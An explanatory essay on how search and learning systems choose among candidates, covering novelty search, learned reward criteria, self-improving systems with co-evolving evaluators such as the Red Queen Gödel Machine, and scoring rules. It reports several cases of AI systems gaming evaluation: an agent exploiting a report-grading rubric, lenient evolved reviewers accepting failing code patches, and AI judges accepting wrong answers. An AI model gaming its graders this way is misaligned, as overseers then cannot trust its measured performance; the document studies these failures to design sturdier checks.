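Lehman and Stanley ran this comparison on simulated robots controlled by small neural networks. They changed only what the evolutionary algorithm rewarded: novelty, closeness to the exit, or nothing (each robot got a random score). The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the exit.

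| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to exit | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, the search that rewarded closeness to the exit got stuck in dead ends near it and did no better than a search guided by random scores. Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed only a third as many trials as the search that rewarded closeness. Novelty search also did better at making a two-legged robot walk, averaging 4.04 metres against 2.88.

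The last row shows how much novelty search depended on the maze being enclosed. With the outer walls removed, a robot could always reach somewhere new by heading in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about mazes. The robots also had sensors that pointed towards the exit, so they had information about the goal even though selection ignored it.

Later tests confirmed novelty search's advantage and its limits. In the hardest maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs and objective-based search in none. In Lehman and Stanley's tests on 360 randomly generated mazes, novelty search solved significantly more than the alternatives, but no method reliably solved many mazes whose shortest route was longer than 80 steps.

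Better objectives can also help. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) splits the reward in a maze into separate objectives for different regions. With 16 or 64 of these, objective-based search outperformed MAP-Elites, a method that rewards diversity. However, splitting the reward by region gives the search much the same information as describing behaviour by position.

### Keeping the best of each kind

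Novelty search does not reward improving a solution once it has found one. *Quality-diversity search*, the family to which MAP-Elites belongs, does. It divides the possible behaviours into kinds and keeps the best candidate of each kind. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) gives the example of a search over robot bodies that returns the fastest tall, heavy robot, the fastest tall, light one, and so on. If a changed copy of one robot belongs to another kind and is faster than the current best of that kind, it replaces it. A design that has stopped improving within one kind can therefore lead to further improvements through another.

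The choice of kinds affects which candidates survive. If the learners in the email run are divided by whether they store their training emails, the search would keep nearest neighbour, the only one that does, and logistic regression, the better of the other two. If they are instead divided by whether they decide by a short series of yes-or-no questions, it would keep the decision tree and logistic regression, even though each learner's error rate is unchanged.

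An archive of varied candidates can help even when a score still guides the search, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found with their hyperagents.

### Algorithms that generate their own tasks

Clune proposes extending this approach to all of AI research. An *AI-generating algorithm* would search for network architectures, learning algorithms and training tasks simultaneously. The proposal is modeled on natural evolution, which produced human intelligence without having it as an objective. Selecting directly for intelligence would fail early on, just as IQ tests would be useless for choosing among bacteria.

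An early step was POET, a program that generates obstacle courses and simulated robots to cross them. When a robot does well enough on a course, POET may copy the course and change it slightly. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too hard for all the current robots nor too easy for any of them, and then copies the best robot into it. Sometimes a robot stopped improving on its course, and a robot from another course replaced it and did much better.

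POET has no final goal, but it has a rule for which courses to keep, and it scores each robot on its own course. Clune calls it a wide open question what a more general task generator should be rewarded for. One suggestion is to reward tasks on which agents make progress and on which experience from earlier tasks helps them learn faster. Clune expects that "we will know it when we see it" in the case of general intelligence, which avoids having to define it in advance but relies on people to recognise it.

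### Language models as judges of what is interesting

A task can be new and learnable but still pointless. For example, an agent could endlessly learn to arrange silverware in slightly different ways. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues that no handwritten formula captures what makes a task interesting. It instead uses a language model to identify interesting tasks, because the model has learned from a vast amount of human writing.

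They tested this in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The language model received a list of tasks the agent could already do and judged which others were interesting. If it judged a task boring, the system multiplied the task's chance of selection by 0.001. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained on tasks chosen at random or by learning progress alone. But the researchers had decided beforehand that 15 tasks were interesting and that 90 others, such as collecting a larger number of logs, were boring. The result therefore shows that the language model's judgement was close enough to theirs to be useful. The prompt also gave the agent's ultimate goal as "to learn as many interestingly different skills as possible". *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the method to environments written as code.

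*Interestingness First Classifiers* (Sato, 2025) applies the idea to learned models. It has a language model rank the features of a dataset by how interesting they are, then builds classifiers from the top ones. Carbon dioxide levels predict very accurately whether a room is occupied, but they are unsurprising, so the method favours humidity, which is less accurate. In another dataset, it found that papers with a colon in the title are more likely to be cited. The method uses interestingness as a selection criterion that competes with accuracy.

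Interestingness is also a learned criterion. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) compares the language model GPT-4o's judgements of images with people's. It then uses GPT-4o's judgements to train a second model to rank images, so that model's standard comes from people only indirectly.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, accept that language models work as judges in practice but doubt that this will generalise, because what a person would learn most from may differ from what a machine would, and a language model has no special insight into what it could still learn. They propose calling something interesting if more computation is likely to reveal a shorter joint description of it and everything the system already knows. They prove that the expected progress falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough,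 and experiments on three simple kinds of computer supported this. Their definition would free the search from human taste, but it still relies on a criterion they chose, a preference for shorter descriptions.

### What decides what counts as new

Novelty search also depends on a choice by the experimenter. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the measure of novelty, like an objective, has to fit the problem. When they described each robot's behaviour only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39, because it could no longer distinguish a robot in a dead end from one equally far from the exit on the right path. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) describes its maze experiments as abandoning objectives absolutely, but the experimenters still chose to describe behaviour by final position.

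Choosing how to measure novelty is harder for learning algorithms than for robots. Suppose the novelty of a spam filter is measured by how many of its labels on 1,000 emails differ from another filter's. Two filters that each get 100 emails wrong can disagree on at most 200. A filter that labels emails by coin toss will disagree with either of them on about 500, so novelty search would prefer it. Lehman and Stanley warn that novelty search may need artificial constraints for classifiers, because nothing limits them the way walls and physics limit a robot.

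Someone also has to decide when to stop the search and which results to keep. In the maze experiments, the search ended when a separate check found that a robot had come within five units of the exit. Without that check, novelty search would have kept producing robots that ended up in slightly different places.

Even the decision to search for novelty may depend on an objective. In *Selecting for Selection*, Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021) evolved strings of 16 bits, with a maximum score of 32. On an easy problem, selecting by score reached 32, while selecting by novelty reached 15.84, no better than random selection at 16.12. Their version of novelty search was weak, because it had no archive and compared the strings themselves. They then used an outer search, judged by the final scores, to learn how to select. It generally learned to favour novelty early and high scores later.

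### Constraints or goals?

Lehman and Stanley reply that novelty is not an objective in the usual sense. An objective describes where a search should go, whereas novelty favours no particular place, changes with every discovery and has little to do with the experimenter's actual goal. Stanley also distinguishes constraints from objectives in Brain Inspired's *BI 086 Ken Stanley* (2020). In evolution, for example, every lineage has to reproduce to continue, but this requirement does not determine what kind of creature will result.

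The distinction is real, because a person who picks final position as the behaviour description does not need to know the route through the maze, or even where the exit is. But a constraint only rules candidates out, whereas novelty search also ranks the remaining candidates and lets the highest-scoring ones reproduce. That makes novelty a selection criterion, even if it is not a goal. A purer use of constraints would let every candidate above some minimum reproduce, although somebody would still have to choose the minimum. Frans and colleagues tried something close to this on their easy problem, with a minimum of 16, and reached an average of 19.66.

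The view therefore replaces the selection criterion with a weaker one. The experimenter has to decide which differences matter, but not which outcome is best. This helps considerably when nobody can describe the steps to a distant goal, and the maze results show that it can determine whether a search succeeds. But it only postpones the regress of standards, because people can still dispute which differences matter, and anyone who wants to use a result must choose among the results. A hospital could collect many kinds of diagnostic system without weighing false alarms against missed illnesses, but it would have to weigh them before using one on patients.

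## The view that the criterion should itself be learned

On this view, software can learn the selection criterion and keep correcting it, so nobody has to write its final form. In one version, the software learns from people's feedback. In the other, the programs that grade candidates improve along with the candidates, and a fixed set of trusted answers keeps the graders from drifting.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) suggest learning a criterion instead of writing one, because users often understand their own objective only implicitly. For example, a hospital may be unable to say how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed illness, but its doctors might still recognise a bad trade-off when they saw one.

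### Treating a stated criterion as evidence

People who state a criterion usually have particular cases in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that software should treat a stated reward function as an observation about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the cases the designer considered. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) sets out the problem, the software knows the stated reward $\tilde r$, the other rewards the designer could have stated, and how the system would behave under each. It has to infer the intended reward $r^*$. To do so, it assumes that designers tend to state rewards that produce good behaviour in the training cases:

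$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \;\propto\; \exp\Bigl(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r^*(\xi) \mid \tilde r\,\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here $\xi$ is what the system does in the training cases when it optimises $\tilde r$, and $\beta$ is large if the designer rarely chooses badly.

Suppose a user tries two spam filters on personal mail. Neither loses a real email, but filter A lets through 40 spam emails and filter B lets through 60. The user says all mistakes should count equally, which selects A. But A would also have won if losing a real email counted ten times as much as letting through a spam email, so the statement is no evidence about which weighting the user wants. The software then has to choose between the filters for a company's mail, where both lose some real emails.

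| Filter | Real emails lost | Spam let through | Cost if mistakes count equally | Cost if lost emails count ten times | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 40 | 45 | 90 | 67.5 |
| B | 1 | 60 | 61 | 70 | 65.5 |

A selector that took the owner literally would choose A. One that assigned equal probability to both weightings would choose B, which has the lower average cost and the better worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use similar caution to plan in unfamiliar situations, and report that it can reduce harmful side effects and reward hacking.

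The owner could also state a separate criterion for the company's mail. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers specify a reward for each environment separately, then looks for a single true reward that would explain them all. This was less work for the designers and led to better performance.

All of this depends on the owner having checked what the stated criterion selected. If the owner just copied a formula from a textbook, the software's conclusions would be based on a criterion that nobody deliberately chose.

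### Learning trade-offs from comparisons

A selector can also show people pairs of results and ask which they prefer. Let $w$ be the number of spam emails let through that would be as bad as one lost email. Suppose a user prefers a filter that loses 2 emails and lets through 40 spam emails to one that loses 5 and lets through 10. Then $2w + 40 < 5w + 10$, so $w$ is more than 10. The same user then prefers losing 4 and letting through 20 to losing 2 and letting through 70, so $w$ is less than 25. The two answers put $w$ between 10 and 25, which is a usable range for a number the user may never have thought about.

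People sometimes choose carelessly, so these methods usually treat choices as noisy. If filters $X$ and $Y$ have costs $c_X$ and $c_Y$ to the user, a common model is

$$P(X \text{ preferred to } Y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (c_Y - c_X)}}.$$

With $w = 20$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the costs in the first comparison are 80 and 110, and the user would choose the better option about 95% of the time. An occasional mistake then shifts the estimate without ruling out the true weight.

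Giovanelli, Tornede and colleagues (2024) built a tuning tool on this principle in *Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning*. Tuning a learner for both accuracy and energy use produces a set of trade-offs rather than a single best setting. Several formulas can score such sets, and a user may pick one that does not match what they want. The tool shows the user pairs of sets, learns a scoring formula from the answers and then tunes the learner by it. It did much better than tuning by a wrongly chosen formula, and about as well as an expert who knew which formula to pick.

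### Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

Users rarely notice the real emails a filter loses, because they never see them. If a user always prefers the filter that lets through less spam, however many real emails it loses, there are several possible explanations for that preference.

| What the user wants | How the user chooses | What the selector should do |
|---|---|---|
| Little spam, and does not mind lost emails | Correctly | Pick the filter that lets through the least spam |
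| Little spam and few lost emails | Overlooks lost emails | Pick a more cautious filter |
| As much spam as possible | Always picks the worse option | Let everything through |
| Nothing in particular | By habit | Anything |

Further comparisons of the same kind would not help, because every row predicts the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy $\pi$, the person's action in every situation, and looks for a pair with

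$$p(R) = \pi.$$

For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function, because one possible planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward. The observer in this argument already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help. If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does on the person's behalf, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

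This resembles Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, and a preference for simplicity is the usual way around that. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here. A short program can work out the policy from any matching pair by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs are almost as simple as that limit, because a short program can build each of them from the policy:

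- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person in fact does

The same trick works on a sensible explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few bits to the explanation and leaves the behaviour unchanged, since $-p$ applied to $-R$ gives $p(R)$. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

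Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. A sensible account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and may describe their own values differently when the order of the questions changes.

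As with Solomonoff induction, the result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that favours the sensible pair, but they would already need to know which pair that was.

### What the result leaves open

People judge what others want and when they make mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, which the two call *normative assumptions*. They think a few such assumptions might be enough for software to infer the rest from data.

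The methods described above already make assumptions of this kind. Inverse reward design assumes that designers choose criteria that work in the cases they consider, and the comparison model assumes that people usually prefer what is better for them. Either assumption rules out the user who wants as much spam as possible. Neither would help with the user who overlooks lost emails, because that user makes the same mistake every time and the comparison model assumes mistakes are random. Someone would have to add the assumption that people tend not to account for emails they never see.

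Software may therefore still be able to learn a criterion from people, but the result shows that it also needs information about which parts of their behaviour are evidence of what they want, and observation alone cannot provide this.

### Learning normativity

Armstrong has suggested giving the learner the right prior information about people. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski replies that somebody must then specify that information or find a way to learn it, which raises the same problem again. Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020) proposes a system that can learn at every level.

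Demski uses *normativity* to mean correct behaviour, or how one should behave. The main example is language. Native speakers make mistakes, grammar books leave things out, and teachers are sometimes wrong, so none of these defines correct English. Children still learn it, and some eventually speak it better than their teachers. Demski wants software to learn what people want in a similar way, by treating all feedback as informative but never final. The software might learn, for instance, that a user's ratings are less reliable just before lunch.

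Something still has to determine how the software learns from such feedback. Demski describes this problem, an engineering form of the regress of standards, as a tower of levels. If people write the criterion themselves, they will get it wrong. If the software learns the criterion, people must specify how it should learn, and they may get that wrong too. If it learns how to learn, they must specify how it should do that, and so on. Each step helps, because rough guidance is available at every level, but it also needs a new specification.

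Demski proposes replacing the tower with a single learner that applies what it learns at one level to all the others. The building block is a *quantilizer*, a selector designed to allow for errors in its own criterion. It takes a value function $V$, a distribution $S$ of options that are probably safe, and a fraction $q$. It draws options from $S$, ranks them by $V$ and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. When selecting among learning algorithms, $S$ might be the choices that experienced data scientists make, $V$ the validation accuracy and $q$ one tenth. If one in a thousand of these choices would be disastrous, the quantilizer makes a disastrous choice at most one time in a hundred, however misleading $V$ is.

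The three inputs also have to come from somewhere, so Demski has other quantilizers choose them. Every quantilizer selects the same kind of package, which contains an output, a value function, a safe distribution and a fraction. Each new package comes from three earlier ones, $a$, $b$ and $c$, which supply one input each. Let $Q$ stand for this operation. Demski looks for a distribution $D$ over packages that satisfies

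$$a, b, c \sim D \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q(V_a, S_b, q_c) \sim D.$$

If the three packages come from $D$, the result also follows $D$, so adding another level changes nothing. Lipman used a fixed point similarly to address the regress of methods. Here, feedback at any level becomes feedback about packages. "This filter is bad" counts against packages that contain the filter. "Lost emails matter more" favours packages whose value functions give lost emails more weight. "People forget the emails they never see" favours packages whose value functions give lower scores to other value functions that ignore this.

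### Where the tower reappears

Demski offers this as a proof of concept that would take an enormous amount of computation, and points out two serious faults. The first is that the rule for turning feedback into changes to the system is fixed, so if the system learns a better way to interpret people, it does not use that to interpret the feedback they give it directly.

The second fault is that many distributions satisfy the condition, and the one the system reaches depends on the packages it starts with. Harmful packages could select successors that look harmless but have subtle flaws, and then disappear. People could remove particular packages from the starting distribution, but the system would not learn from this to recognise similar ones, because nothing above the top level selected the removed packages. The only solution Demski sees is to work directly with distributions that already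 satisfy the condition, but Demski does not know how to find them without running code that might be harmful.

People would also struggle to give useful feedback far up the tower, since it is hard to judge a rule for judging rules. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski accepts that people can give feedback at only a limited number of levels, and therefore considers it critical that the system share information across levels.

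A commenter on the 2020 post suggests that the system start by assuming that somebody is trying to communicate with it. It could then treat everything it receives, including its own source code, as a message, and might recognise a programming error as something its designers did not mean. Demski objects that this builds in a particular model of communication, which the system might never be able to improve on.

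Demski's proposal has a fixed rule for applying feedback, and the commenter's has a fixed model of what messages mean. Both reduce how much people have to get right at the outset, but neither shows that a system could start without any standard and learn one.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

The other version of the view starts from a practical problem with self-improving systems. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that every such system substitutes some signal for human judgement and can only get as good as that signal. It found 318 papers on self-evaluation, 82% of them from 2026.

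*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the most developed system of this kind. The name refers to biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that species keep evolving because their competitors do. The system extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine, including its use of clade metaproductivity to choose which agents to build on. Each entry in its archive holds agents that do tasks, evaluators that grade their work, and a meta-agent that can edit all of them.

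If evaluators could change at any time, an agent's score might rise only because its grader had become more lenient. The search therefore runs in *epochs*, with one *frozen evaluator* grading everything in each epoch. Meanwhile, the search breeds new evaluators, called *challengers*. At the end of the epoch, it compares them with the current evaluator on the *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with known answers. If the evaluators review scientific papers, for example, the anchor consists of papers that a conference accepted or rejected.

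The comparison is deliberately cautious. An evaluator $e$ that has judged $S_e$ anchor examples correctly and $F_e$ incorrectly gets the score

$$BB(e) = \text{5th percentile of } \mathrm{Beta}(1 + S_e,\, 1 + F_e),$$

where the Beta distribution describes how accurate the evaluator might be, given its record so far.

| Evaluator | Correct on the anchor | Accuracy | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|
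| Current evaluator | 80 of 100 | 80% | 0.73 |
| First challenger | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.64 |
| Second challenger | 88 of 100 | 88% | 0.81 |

The second challenger becomes the new evaluator. The first has the highest estimated accuracy, but ten examples are too few to rely on. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor, a replacement can be at most $2\eta$ less accurate than the evaluator it replaces.

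The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. Suppose a writing agent had 18 of 20 papers accepted by the old reviewer and gets 8 of 20 accepted by a stricter new one. Pooling the results gives it 65%, ahead of a newcomer with 11 of 20 under the new reviewer. Erasing the old scores puts the newcomer ahead, 55% to 40%. In a run without erasure, new evaluators hardly changed the ranking of agents. Since agents need new scores after each replacement, the epochs double in length, which limits total regrading to at most twice the number of evaluations in the search.

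### What co-evolution gained

Iacob and colleagues compared the Red Queen Gödel Machine with a version of hyperagents that uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search and keeps its evaluators fixed. They tested coding agents on Polyglot and on DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks. They used panels of AI judges to evaluate papers and proofs. The table shows the best agents from each search. The last two columns leave out the judge that the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolved for itself.

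| Test | Fixed evaluators | Red Queen | Fixed, own judge left out | Red Queen, own judge left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% | – | – |
| Polyglot tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% | – | – |
| Papers accepted | 21.8% | 40.5% | 25.7% | 43.7% |
| Mean proof grade (out of 7) | 3.73 | 4.33 | 3.60 | 4.03 |

The coding gains are small. On DeepSWE's 28 held-out tasks, the lead was 23 to 21, and it shrank to one task when both agents had more computation for reasoning. On Polyglot, the lead was three tasks out of 166, although the Red Queen search used fewer tokens (the units of text that a language model processes).

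The DeepSWE gain also probably did not come from better grading. The search replaced its code reviewer 11 times, and the winning coder appeared after the third replacement. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, so their grades carried almost no information. The final reviewer was much stricter, accepting 21% of failing patches and 35% of passing ones. The coder may instead have gained directly from the code changes, since 83% of the accepted ones affected code it shared with the reviewer or changed both roles.

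The gain in paper writing is much larger. After about the same amount of search as the fixed-evaluator writer, the Red Queen writer already had 38.8% of its papers accepted. Its lead does not depend on its own reviewer, as the table shows. But all four reviewers were AI systems, and the one evolved by the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human ones. The strictest of the four accepted 1% of the fixed-evaluator writer's papers and 5% of the best Red Queen writer's. The experiment shows that co-evolved writers are better at getting papers accepted by several automated reviewers, but not whether scientists would prefer those papers.

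In another experiment, the system could not replace its reviewer, and the reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers. Its decisions then no longer distinguished better writers from worse ones, so they could not guide the search.

In proof writing, the advantage appeared only in a longer search. An earlier Red Queen prover got the same mean grade as the fixed-evaluator one, 3.73, and the search used about four times as many tokens to find the better prover as the fixed-evaluator search used to find its best. Iacob and colleagues also tested a human-designed prover, which got a mean grade of 4.07. The best Red Queen prover beat it when all three graders on the panel are counted, but *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) points out that without the system's own grader it only matches the human-designed prover, 4.03 to 4.08. The difference is clearer for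 full marks. The system's own grader gave full marks to 60% of the Red Queen proofs and 55% of the human-designed prover's. The other two graders gave full marks to 40% and 45% of the Red Queen proofs, and both gave them to 55% of the human-designed prover's. With only 20 problems, none of these differences is firm.

A test that leaves out a system's own judge can still be unfair, because AI judges can share mistakes. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* describes a self-training experiment in which the share of answers a judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors.

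### Growing a metric from ten examples

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, use a much smaller anchor of ten reference examples. Their system builds a metric out of small programs that each detect one kind of flaw. It searches for combinations of these detectors that agree with the examples, and also considers how far the detectors agree with each other on unlabelled outputs. A second anchor, kept out of the search, serves as an audit. People can read the finished metric, which is harder to do with a language model's judgements. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) groups the system with others that keep revising their own reward functions and grading rubrics.

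An agent uses the metric to improve its skills while the metric evolves. On coding, database queries and report writing, the agent improved 88% to 110% as much as it did when guided by correct answers or the best available rubric.

Ten examples are so few that a metric agreeing with all of them would score only 0.76 on the Red Queen Gödel Machine's cautious measure. The system needed outside checks to make up for this. When the agent learned to exploit the rubric for reports, an independent judge caught the problem, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues repaired the metric by adding one detector. Afterwards, another judge preferred the improved agent's reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. When the researchers removed the safeguards based on the anchor, the metric no longer detected anything useful.

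### A learned objective inside a fixed one

A system can learn one objective and still take another as given. DiscoRL, which Oh, Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a clear case. In most reinforcement learning, researchers write the rule by which an agent learns from experience, including the quantities it should try to predict. DiscoRL uses a neural network to produce the targets that the agent learns towards, and some of the predictions have no meaning fixed in advance. The system adjusts the network's parameters $\eta$ to increase

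$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]\right],$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is a game, $\theta$ is an agent trained by the learned rule, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less. The rule it found outperformed the best handmade ones on a standard set of 57 Atari games and also worked well on games it had not seen.

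DiscoRL learns what each agent should aim at from moment to moment, so people have to design less of the training loss by hand. The rewards $r_t$ come from the games, and the system cannot revise them. If a game gave points for something useless, DiscoRL would look for a rule that made agents better at earning them.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine has a similar structure. Its evaluator is frozen within each epoch but can change between epochs, as DiscoRL's targets can change during training. However, the anchor determines which changes are kept.

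### What the anchor does for the regress

An anchor makes it possible to compare two criteria without using either to judge itself, which the other self-modifying systems could not do. A new reviewer replaces the old one when it agrees better with decisions that neither reviewer made. But the trusted answers come from outside the search: conference decisions, human grades for Olympiad proofs, and tests that programmers wrote. In *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), an informal account of their system, Iacob and colleagues say that training an evaluator on known answers "just moves the problem one level higher", because agents eventually outgrow the evaluator. Their system replaces the evaluator as the agents improve but keeps the trusted answers.

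The anchor does let people supply examples of good and bad work instead of a formula that separates them, and people are often better at judging cases than at stating rules.

Examples still leave much undecided, however, because evaluators that agree on the anchor can disagree elsewhere. The anchor used by Iacob and colleagues did not cover AI-written papers. They wanted a reviewer that was equally strict with human and AI authors, so they added a reward for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer treated both groups alike but agreed with the conference's decisions on 80% of papers, compared with 84% for the most accurate reviewers in the search. The anchor could not show whether equal treatment justified losing four percentage points of agreement, so the researchers made that judgment themselves and decided that it did.

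They acknowledge that a biased anchor would mislead evaluators and that even a good one limits evaluators to the distinctions it already contains. They hope to add further objectives and use the anchor only as a safeguard, but somebody would have to choose those objectives. Demski's approach would let the system treat the anchor as uncertain too. That would help when the trusted answers are wrong, but the system would need another way to distinguish corrections from mistakes.

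Suppose a hospital uses its doctors' past diagnoses as the anchor for an evaluator of diagnostic systems. If the doctors regularly missed an early sign of some illness, the anchor records those patients as healthy, and the search will favour evaluators that penalise systems for detecting the sign. The search cannot correct this error, because any evaluator that counted those patients as ill would score lower against the anchor. The hospital could correct the anchor using later medical records, which would show that the diagnoses were wrong.

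## How the scoring rule changes which learner wins

Even with perfectly accurate records, the hospital would still need a *scoring rule*, the formula that turns a model's outputs and the true answers into a number. Two sensible scoring rules can rank the same learners differently on the same data. When they do, the choice of rule determines which learner wins, so it matters how easily this happens and whether there is a mathematical reason to prefer one rule.

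### Brier score and log loss

Many models output probabilities instead of labels. Suppose forecasters X and Y each assess ten events, all of which occur. X gives nine of them a probability of 0.95 and the tenth 0.01, while Y gives every event 0.65.

Two common rules for scoring such forecasts are the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, and *log loss*:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (q_i - y_i)^2 \qquad\quad \text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl[\,y_i \ln q_i + (1 - y_i)\ln(1 - q_i)\,\bigr]$$

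Here $q_i$ is the forecast for event $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Log loss thus depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better for both.

| | Each of the first nine events | Tenth event | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Brier score | 0.0025 | 0.9801 | 0.100 |
| Y, Brier score | 0.1225 | 0.1225 | 0.123 |
| X, log loss | 0.051 | 4.605 | 0.507 |
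| Y, log loss | 0.431 | 0.431 | 0.431 |

X wins on the Brier score and Y wins on log loss because of the tenth event. A single forecast can add at most 1 to the Brier total, but there is no limit to how much it can add to log loss. If X had given the tenth event a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.01, X would have won on both rules. If X had given it 0, X's log loss would have been infinite, while its Brier score would have risen only to 0.102.

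### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters expect their best score when they report the probabilities they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $b$ and reports $q$. The Brier penalty will be $(1-q)^2$ if the event occurs and $q^2$ if it does not, so the forecaster expects

$$b(1-q)^2 + (1-b)q^2 = (q-b)^2 + b(1-b).$$

The last term does not depend on the forecaster's report, and the first is zero only when $q = b$. The honest report is therefore the best one, so the Brier score is proper. Log loss is also proper, because $-b\ln q - (1-b)\ln(1-q)$ has its minimum at $q = b$, the only point where its slope is zero.

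Some natural rules fail this test. One example is a rule that sets the penalty to the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%. A selector that used this rule would favour overconfident models.

Propriety is a good reason to reject the absolute difference, but the Brier score and log loss are both proper, and they can rank two models differently however much data there is. Suppose 1% of a hospital's patients have a certain illness. One model gives every patient a probability of 0.01%, and another gives every patient 5%. Over a very large number of patients, the first model has the better Brier score (0.0100 versus 0.0115), and the second has the better log loss (0.081 versus 0.092). Both rules would give a better score to a model that gave every patient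 1%, but they differ in which error they penalize more.

### Who benefits from which forecast

People use forecasts to make decisions, and the two rules differ in which decisions they count most. If losing a real email is ten times as bad as letting spam through, a filter should delete an email only when the probability of spam is above 10/11, or about 91%. In general, if the loss from acting wrongly is $t$ and the loss from wrongly doing nothing is $1-t$, it is best to act when the probability that action is right is above $t$.

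When an event occurs after a forecast of $q$, everyone whose threshold is above $q$ has wrongly done nothing. The first integral below adds up their losses with equal weight on every threshold $t$, and the second weights each threshold by $1/(t(1-t))$.

$$\int_q^1 (1-t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)^2 \qquad\quad \int_q^1 \frac{1-t}{t(1-t)}\,dt = -\ln q$$

The Brier score and log loss both add up the losses from yes-or-no decisions made at every probability threshold t, but they weight the thresholds differently. At each threshold, a missed event adds a loss of 1 − t and a false alarm adds a loss of t. If an event occurs after a forecast of p, the forecast missed it at every threshold above p. Weighting those thresholds equally gives a total loss of (1 − p)²/2, which is half the Brier penalty, and weighting them by 1/(t(1 − t)) gives −ln p, which is log loss. The same weights work for events that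 do not occur. Log loss therefore gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%, while the Brier score weights them equally.

This explains the case of X and Y. Someone who acts only on forecasts above 80% would have acted on nine of the ten events with X's forecasts and on none with Y's. Someone who acts on forecasts above 5% would have acted on all ten with Y's forecasts and missed one with X's, so neither forecaster is better for everybody. An email filter's owner who knows that the right threshold is 91% doesn't need either average and can count each lost email as ten mistakes. The averages are useful when a model will serve many people whose thresholds nobody knows, and choosing a rule then amounts to guessing about those thresholds.

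### Ten methods and eight measures

The classic test of how much the scoring rule matters for real learners is *An Empirical Comparison of Supervised Learning Algorithms*, published by Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil in 2006. They compared ten learning methods on eleven classification problems using eight measures, including accuracy, squared error, log loss and several measures of how well a model ranks cases from likely to unlikely.

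Boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, ranked cases very well but did badly on squared error and log loss. Their probabilities were poorly *calibrated*. When a model is well calibrated, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. After each model's probabilities were corrected with a simple function fitted to separate data, boosted trees were the best method overall.

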